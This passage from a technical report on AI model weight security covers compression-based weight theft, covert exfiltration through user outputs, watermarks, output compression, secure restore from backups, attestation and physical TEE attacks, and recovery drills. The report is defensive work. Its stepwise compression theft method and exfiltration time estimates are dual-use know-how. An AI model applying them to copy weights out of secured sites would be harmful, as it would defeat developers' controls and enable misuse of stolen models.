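Lossless compression shrinks 2-byte weights by only about 30 percent, so the illustrative model would still take 14 days to send. Compressing it further produces an inexact copy. Developers already round weights to 4 bits to make models cheaper to run, which would shrink the illustrative model to 500 GB.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, show that a thief can go much further. Ordinary compression has to leave the model fast to run, whereas a thief can spend days repairing it afterwards. Their method works as follows:

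1. Split each layer's weights into small groups.
2. Sort similar groups into clusters, and store only the cluster number for each group, plus one typical example per cluster.
3. Repeat this up to four times on the error that remains.
4. After the theft, rebuild the approximate weights and train the model briefly to repair the damage.

They tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a model of 1.5 billion parameters, and repaired it with 1 billion tokens of training, about 0.01 percent of what its original training used. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent. The last two columns apply the same compression to the illustrative model:

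| Bits per weight | MMLU score (Qwen2-1.5B) | Illustrative model | Time at 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 56.5% | 2 TB | 20 days |
| 2.03 | 55.5% | 254 GB | 2.5 days |
| 1.15 | 54.9% | 144 GB | 1.4 days |
| 0.58 | 48.4% | 73 GB | 17 hours |

Brown and colleagues describe compression to 1.15 bits per weight as 16-fold, but starting from 16 bits it is closer to 14-fold. A model with random weights scored 25.6 percent after the same repair training, so the compressed weights must have preserved most of the knowledge.

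The larger Qwen2-7B lost more, with its score falling from 70.5 to 61.2 percent at 2.26 bits, though it had only a twentieth as much repair training. Brown and colleagues nevertheless suggest that very large models may be easier to compress, and that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold. They base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and didn't test whether the compressed Llama model still worked. Until someone does, about 14-fold is the safer figure for a copy that keeps nearly all of the original's quality.

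#### How long a theft would take

Brown and colleagues also estimate the time needed to steal a model of 1.8 trillion parameters from a public service. Their thief controls 200,000 user accounts and hides stolen data in a tenth of the output sent to them. Then

days = compressed size ÷ (daily output per account × accounts × share hidden)

They assume 32-fold compression and a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day. Their inputs give these results:

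| Daily output per account | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days, 0.2% chance of success | 188 days, 83% |
| 10 pages of text and an image | 118 days, 89% | 4 days, 99.6% |

The estimate favors the thief by assuming compression to half a bit per weight. None of the quality tests went that low, and the small model had already lost 8 points at 0.58 bits. At 14-fold compression, the text-only theft takes about 430 days. The detection rate is a guess, and it doesn't change with how active the thief is. The estimate also leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's machines, which somebody might notice.

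In tests of possible defences, training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. A watermark hidden in the weights was more promising. It records when and where a copy originated, takes a tenth of a second to calculate, and survived a short period of further training, though it wasn't tested against deliberate removal. A developer with several off-site copies could mark each one differently to find out which had leaked. The watermark slightly alters the weights, so each copy would need its own hash.

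### A small backup shows that a small theft is possible

A developer could use the same compression for a backup. At 1.15 bits per weight, the illustrative model would leave the enclave in 1.4 days. If the repair training again took about 1/7,000 of the original amount, it would cost less than $30,000.

If the developer can restore a useful model from 144 GB, a thief can too, so an outbound limit meant to delay a theft by 20 days now delays one by a day and a half. The developer therefore has to base the limit on the size of the smallest useful copy, not the size of the files on disk. A 20-day delay would require a limit of 7.2 GB a day for the 144 GB copy, or 3.6 GB a day for the 73 GB copy. RAND's advice to assume weights at least ten times smaller supports this approach, but a factor of exactly ten now looks too low.

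A thief may accept a worse copy of a model than its developer would, so any copy good enough to serve as a backup is also worth stealing, and so are many that aren't good enough. The developer wants the exact model that passed its safety tests. Compression and repair training could weaken the model's refusals to help with weapons or cyberattacks, which a thief might consider an improvement.

Updates partly avoid this problem, because a 30 GB update is of little use without the full copy it belongs to. A limit can let updates through in a reasonable time while making the theft of a complete model take longer. This advantage is lost if the thief already has the earlier version, perhaps from a break-in at a less secure site, or if the developer started from someone else's openly published weights. In both cases, the thief needs only the changes, and at 100 GB a day could take those from a whole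 RL stage in as little as a day and a half.

### Compressing the answers instead

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that defenders can use compression too. The outbound limit has to be high enough to serve users, but text is generally easier to compress than weights, so a developer that compresses its model's answers can lower the limit without cutting the service.

The paper's lossless method uses a language model to predict each word, so predictable words take up very little space. On real chatbot conversations, the standard program gzip reduced the text to 77 percent of its original size by the paper's measure. A language model with adapters for different topics reduced it to 10 percent. If the illustrative 100 GB a day consisted entirely of gzipped text, the developer could lower the limit to about 13 GB. Stealing a 144 GB copy would then take 11 days instead of 1.4.

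Asking the model to rewrite its answers more briefly shrinks them to around 3 percent of their original size but changes their wording. In the most extreme version, a small model outside the enclave asks ten yes-or-no questions of a stronger model inside it and then corrects its own answer, so only 10 bits leave. Among problems that a stronger model could solve, this fixed 23 to 72 percent of the small model's failures on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. However, the stronger model could see the correct answers during these tests, which it couldn't do in a real service. On the easier tests, much of the improvement also appeared when the small model answered its own questions.

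Decompression also requires the receiver to run the same language model as the sender and get exactly the same predictions, so the rounding differences that make training hard to repeat can garble an answer. The savings apply only to text, so a service that sends images or video would still need a much higher limit.

The lossless method seems the most useful of these. It would make theft considerably slower, but it would slow the backup just as much. At 13 GB a day, a 30 GB update takes more than two days and the full weights take five months, so the developer would still have to send full copies out on drives.

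## Restoring a model and testing that the restore works

A full copy shipped on a drive is only useful if the developer can restore a working model from it. After losing the primary site, the developer has to declare a disaster, choose a copy, assemble the key holders and bring the data to a secured site. Staff there check the data, load it onto whatever chips are available, and compare the restored model with the original before resuming work. Any of these steps can fail even if the drive is undamaged.

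### Declaring the loss and choosing a copy

When a disaster is declared, the vault staff release the ciphertext and the key custodians come together. A thief who wants this to happen might fake a disaster or exaggerate a small one. Before acting, the vault staff and the key custodians should each confirm the loss for themselves, for instance by calling a number they already have or sending someone to look. The people authorized to declare a disaster may be in the building during a fire, so each needs a deputy who works elsewhere.

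After a fire, the best copy to restore is the newest one that passed its checks at the vault. After an intrusion, the developer needs a copy made before the intruder arrived, but the arrival date may be unknown. The intruder may have arrived before the earliest trace that investigators find.

Suppose the vault holds weekly copies that are 3, 10, 17 and 24 days old, and the earliest trace of an intruder is 15 days old. The 17-day-old copy predates the trace by only two days, and an intruder can easily go that long without leaving one. The 24-day-old copy is safer, but restoring it loses another week of training, which cost $14 million in the earlier example. If the earliest trace is 40 days old, all four copies are suspect. The developer then has to go back to an older intermediate save, which holds only the 2 TB of weights, and restart the optimizer's averages from zero.

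The intruder may have changed the small files instead of the weights. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) lists random seeds, configuration and other Python objects among the things a correct restart needs. PyTorch, the most widely used training software, has traditionally saved such objects in the pickle format, and loading a pickle file can run code hidden in it. An infected checkpoint could let the intruder into the new site. The developer can prevent this by saving everything in formats that can't contain code and taking the training code from a reviewed version stored separately.

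### Bringing the data in

The outbound limit doesn't slow this step, because it applies only to data leaving a site. Staff can read the cartridge into the new site at full speed. But the new site must be secure before the cartridge arrives, and RAND estimates that SL3 controls take six to 12 months to put in place, so nobody can prepare a site after the disaster.

The draft SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) requires all data from outside to wait in an isolated staging area until it passes screening. A backup returning after weeks off-site should wait there too. Screening tools that look for malicious text or images can't inspect encrypted weights, so staff have to rely on signatures and hashes.

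### Releasing the key to the right machines

The custodians need some assurance that the machine asking for the key is running the approved software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a procedure for machines that serve models, and it would also suit a restore:

1. The receiving machine copies the encrypted checkpoint into a trusted execution environment, which can't read it yet.
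2. The environment creates a temporary key pair. It puts the public key into its attestation, the signed statement of what hardware and software it is running.
3. It sends the attestation and the wrapped data key to a key service elsewhere.
4. The key service checks the attestation, unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.

Only the environment that made the request has the matching private key, so nobody who intercepts the reply can decrypt it. For a backup, the key service can be the offline HSM that requires three custodians to approve each use. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly suggest keeping the service offline until someone needs to decrypt the weights. They also recommend logging every use.

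The list of approved software needs as much care as the key. If it still includes a retired version with a known flaw, an attacker can run that version and exploit the flaw to obtain the key. A backup may stay in the vault for years, so the custodians should review the list before every restore.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that anyone who can edit the conditions for releasing a key can, in effect, decrypt the model. During a recovery, someone will probably ask for a quick edit because the replacement hardware isn't on the approved list. That edit should need the same approvals as releasing the key.

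#### Attestation and physical access

Attestation gives much weaker protection against someone who can open the machine. In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on trusted execution environments, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Intel acknowledges that WireTap and Battering RAM can expose secrets in one of its protected environments, including the keys that sign attestations. TEE.fail appeared in October, weeks after the other two (The Hacker News, 2025), and works on newer servers.

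In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that counted as fully up to date. They used second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. With the key they could produce false attestations, and they ran work on an unprotected GPU while passing NVIDIA's check. Thiergart and colleagues explain that the GPU is exposed because NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor's trusted execution environment for memory isolation and code verification.

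Intel considers physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of its memory encryption, and it took the same position on TEE.fail (Intel, 2025). It advises anyone relying on attestation to find out how the machines are physically protected. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix current processors with an update, so they expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. They suggest checking a machine's location, or releasing secrets only to individual processors known to be in secure places.

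A developer can follow this advice by registering the processors at the second site before any disaster, because chips rented in a hurry won't be on the register. At a guarded site, attestation can still catch a wrong or altered software version, but it can't replace the guards.

### Loading the checkpoint onto a different cluster

Training software splits each weight matrix into *shards*, one per GPU. The replacement cluster will probably have a different number of GPUs, so the software has to split the matrices again, which is called *resharding*.

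*ByteCheckpoint* (2024) describes how to split a checkpoint across a different number of GPUs while loading it. An index file records which part of the matrix each saved shard contains. Each GPU's software looks up the shards that overlap with the part it needs and reads only those sections. Suppose four GPUs each saved 300 rows of a 1,200-row matrix, and the new cluster has three GPUs with 400 rows each. The second GPU needs rows 401 to 800, so it reads the last 200 rows of the second shard and the first 200 of the third. *ByteCheckpoint* divides the record of the run's position in the training data in a similar way.

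Low-precision formats add a complication, which a recent NVIDIA system handles. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, trained a model of 2 trillion parameters on up to 12,288 GPUs. With one of the 1-byte formats they use, every GPU's shard has the same number of rows, which must be a multiple of 32. Where necessary, the software adds rows of zeros at the end of the matrix. One matrix in DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 512 rows:

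- On 64 GPUs, the first 16 shards hold all the real rows and the other 48 contain only zeros, so the matrix takes up four times its normal size.
- On 16 GPUs, each shard has 32 real rows and needs no zeros.

(In practice, Fan and colleagues avoid the waste by keeping this matrix whole on every GPU.) Their checkpoints leave out the zeros, so the saved file doesn't depend on how many GPUs the old cluster had. The software recalculates how many zeros the new cluster needs.

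The replacement cluster may also mix several types of GPU. *Diving into 3D Parallelism with Heterogeneous Spot Instance GPUs* (2025) describes a method that saves each layer separately, then splits and reassembles the matrices to fit the new mix of GPUs.

A copy recovered from a serving site needs more work. *AdNanny* (2026) used published DeepSeek weights for further training, but they were in a 1-byte format that its training software couldn't load. It had to convert the numbers to 2 bytes, group the matrices by layer, rename them and cut a shard for each GPU.

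Engineers following the SL5 draft can't improvise such a converter during a recovery. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside weight enclaves and require developers to test and sign all code before it goes in. The developer therefore has to write the conversion tools and get them approved while the primary site is still running.

Resharding adds little time to a recovery that takes days. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Direct Model State Migration for Elastic Training of Large Language Models* that moving a run to a different set of GPUs through saved files often takes tens to hundreds of seconds. Copying directly between GPUs was 2.3 to 6.4 times faster, but that isn't possible after a fire has destroyed the old GPUs.

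If the new cluster has half as many GPUs, each one can process two batches of data before the software updates the weights. Each step then takes about 20 seconds instead of 10, but it uses the same amount of data, so the learning rate can stay the same.

### Checking the data and the model

Before encrypting a checkpoint, the enclave should hash every complete matrix. It signs these hashes and those of the encrypted pieces described earlier, and the developer stores both lists away from the cartridge so that someone who alters the copy can't also replace the lists. Staff at the new site check the encrypted pieces as they come off the tape. The matrix hashes are used to check the model after loading, because resharding rearranges the data and the hashes of the original pieces no longer apply.

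Matching hashes, like authentication tags, show only that the checkpoint hasn't changed since the developer saved it, not that the saved weights were sound. Hashes also can't detect a wrong setting in the software that runs the model. The developer therefore has to test how the restored model behaves.

For a released model, the developer can record the model's word probabilities on a few thousand fixed prompts beforehand and compare them with the restored model's. The results won't match exactly on a different type of chip, because different chips round differently. Running the same prompts on a second type of chip in advance shows how large the normal differences are. A wrong tokenizer or a misplaced shard causes much larger differences.

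A restored training run can be checked against the log of the original run, which continued for some days after the checkpoint was saved. The log records the *loss*, the model's error on the training data, at every step, and is small enough to leave the enclave every day. If the data position and random states are right, the restored run's loss should closely follow the old log at first. Damaged weights will usually show up immediately, but damaged optimizer averages may take longer to affect the loss. A test of 1,000 steps takes less than three hours.

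Neither comparison helps if the original was already damaged. To detect that, the developer needs tests that don't rely on the original as the standard, such as exam questions with known answers, requests the model should refuse, and the same tests run on an older copy. Even these can miss a backdoor that only one particular input triggers, so after an intrusion, the age of a copy is better evidence that it is undamaged than a good test result.

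If a released model's hashes match and there was no intrusion, the developer doesn't need to repeat every safety test, because the weights are the same ones that already passed. But the filters that screen prompts and answers are separate systems, and they have to work before users return.

### How long the recovery takes

The times below are illustrative. They assume that a secured second site has chips reserved for the full 14 TB checkpoint:

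| Step | Mainly depends on | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the loss and declare a disaster | People | 6 |
| Approve the restore and open the vault | People | 12 |
| Drive the cartridge to the site | Transport | 10 |
| Read the tape and check the encrypted pieces | Copying | 10 |
| Check the machines and release the key | People and keys | 4 |
| Decrypt, reshard and load | Copying | 2 |
| Test the restored run | People and chips | 24 |
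| Total | | 68 |

Copying takes 12 of the 68 hours. The custodians can gather while others fetch and read the cartridge, so they have 32 hours before anyone has to wait for them.

If the developer has to find chips first and this takes 14 days, the recovery takes 15.5 days and misses the 14-day target, because the last three steps can't begin until the chips are ready. Faster tape drives wouldn't help, since those steps would still have to wait for the chips. To meet the target, the developer would need to find chips within 12.5 days.

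For a released model, reading and loading the 2 TB of weights takes about two hours, which brings the total to 34 hours before testing can start. The two-day target leaves 14 hours for tests. A developer whose tests take longer should choose a shorter set in advance, since people under pressure may skip important tests.

Once the model is running again, the cartridge and the working copy are in the same building, so another fire could destroy both. The cartridge should go back to the vault as soon as the data on disk has passed its checks.

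### How often restores fail

On 31 January 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab accidentally deleted its main database while fixing another problem. The company then discovered that its regular database backups didn't exist. The backup program had been failing because its version didn't match the database's, and the mail system had rejected the warning emails. GitLab recovered most of the data only because an engineer had happened to make another copy six hours earlier. Restoring from that copy took about 18 hours, mainly because the disks were slow.

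The Veeam survey mentioned earlier suggests that incomplete recovery is common, but it can't separate failed restores from backups that attackers had already destroyed. It also covers ordinary business data, so it doesn't give a failure rate for model checkpoints.

AI developers have more practice than most companies at loading their backups. A run that fails every few hours reloads a checkpoint hundreds of times, so engineers soon notice if loading doesn't work. But those reloads come from nearby storage and usually go back onto the same cluster, so they don't test the cartridge, the custodians or the replacement hardware. If each of the seven steps in the table independently works 95 percent of the time, the whole recovery works at the first attempt only 70 percent of the time.

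### Drills that don't expose the weights

The safest drill uses a dummy model the same size as the real one. An openly published model of about 1 trillion parameters works better than random numbers because staff can check its answers after the restore. A few steps of training produce optimizer averages to fill the rest of the 14 TB. If the dummy is written to tape inside the enclave, a thief could put the real weights on the cartridge instead, so the cartridge has to leave under the same checks as a real backup. Making the dummy tape outside avoids that risk but doesn't test the station that writes the real backups.

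In a *sealed restore*, staff take a real cartridge to a guarded room with no outgoing connection, decrypt it and compare the hashes. Only a short report leaves the room, and staff then destroy or securely erase the disks. This is the only drill that shows whether the real copy is readable, but it creates another readable copy of the weights for several hours. Checking the hashes takes only ordinary computers and disks, while testing the model's answers also requires GPUs.

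A key-holder exercise tests the real key shares without using a checkpoint. The developer wraps a dummy data key with the backup's public key and asks the key holders to unwrap it on the offline HSM. Calling them without warning also shows how many can come at short notice.

| Drill | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy model | Transport, tape drives, resharding, speed | The real cartridge and keys |
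| Sealed restore | The real cartridge and its key | The full cluster, recovery under pressure |
| Key-holder exercise | Key shares, custodians' availability | All handling of the checkpoint |

Running all three still leaves gaps. Staff know they are in a drill, and the drill may depend on something that would be lost with the primary site, such as its phone directory or login system. The developer can find these dependencies by forbidding any contact with the primary site during the drill and excluding the staff who work there.

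A few successful drills are weak evidence that the process is reliable. Even if recovery failed 22 percent of the time, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that 12 drills all succeeded. Drills are more useful for finding faults, so the developer should repeat them after every change of tape drive, custodian or cluster.

### Emergency exceptions

During a disaster, someone may propose lifting the outbound limit to save the newest checkpoint, or restoring the model to an ordinary rented cloud. Even a brief exception of either kind could let a thief copy the weights, and ending the exception would not get them back.

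An intruder who knows that the developer lifts the transfer limit in emergencies also has a reason to cause one. A small fire or a ransomware attack might be enough. The simplest rule is never to lift the limit, and to carry drives out under guard if the building is still safe to enter. The developer may then lose a few days of training, but it can plan for that loss.

Using an unsecured cloud is easier to justify when users are waiting, but it would usually still be better to offer a reduced service from a secured site, or to run an older model whose theft would do less harm. Suppose each day without the model costs $5 million and the cloud would save 14 days, or $70 million. If a theft would cost $10 billion, as in the earlier example, using the cloud makes sense only if the added chance of theft is below 0.7 percent, and nobody could establish that for an unfamiliar data centre within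 a few hours.

The developer should decide who can authorize an exception before one is needed. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve any deliberate copy of the full weights, and an emergency copy is more dangerous than a planned one. At least one approver should have no responsibility for revenue or launch dates. The approval should name the checkpoint, the destination and the time the exception ends. Approvers should also confirm each other's identities by a method agreed beforehand, since an attacker can imitate an executive's voice on the phone.

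Requiring several approvals slows a restore. NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of delay when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response, in a discussion of two-person authorization that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce. A stalled training run doesn't need that kind of response, but a model that hospitals or emergency services depend on might. The developer can prepare for that case by keeping a working copy at a secured serving site.

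The custodians should be free to refuse a request to release the key, even from the chief executive. Decrypting the backup takes three of the five key shares, so an executive acting alone can't do it. If the custodians refuse wrongly, the recovery takes longer, but the developer still has the cartridge and can try again.
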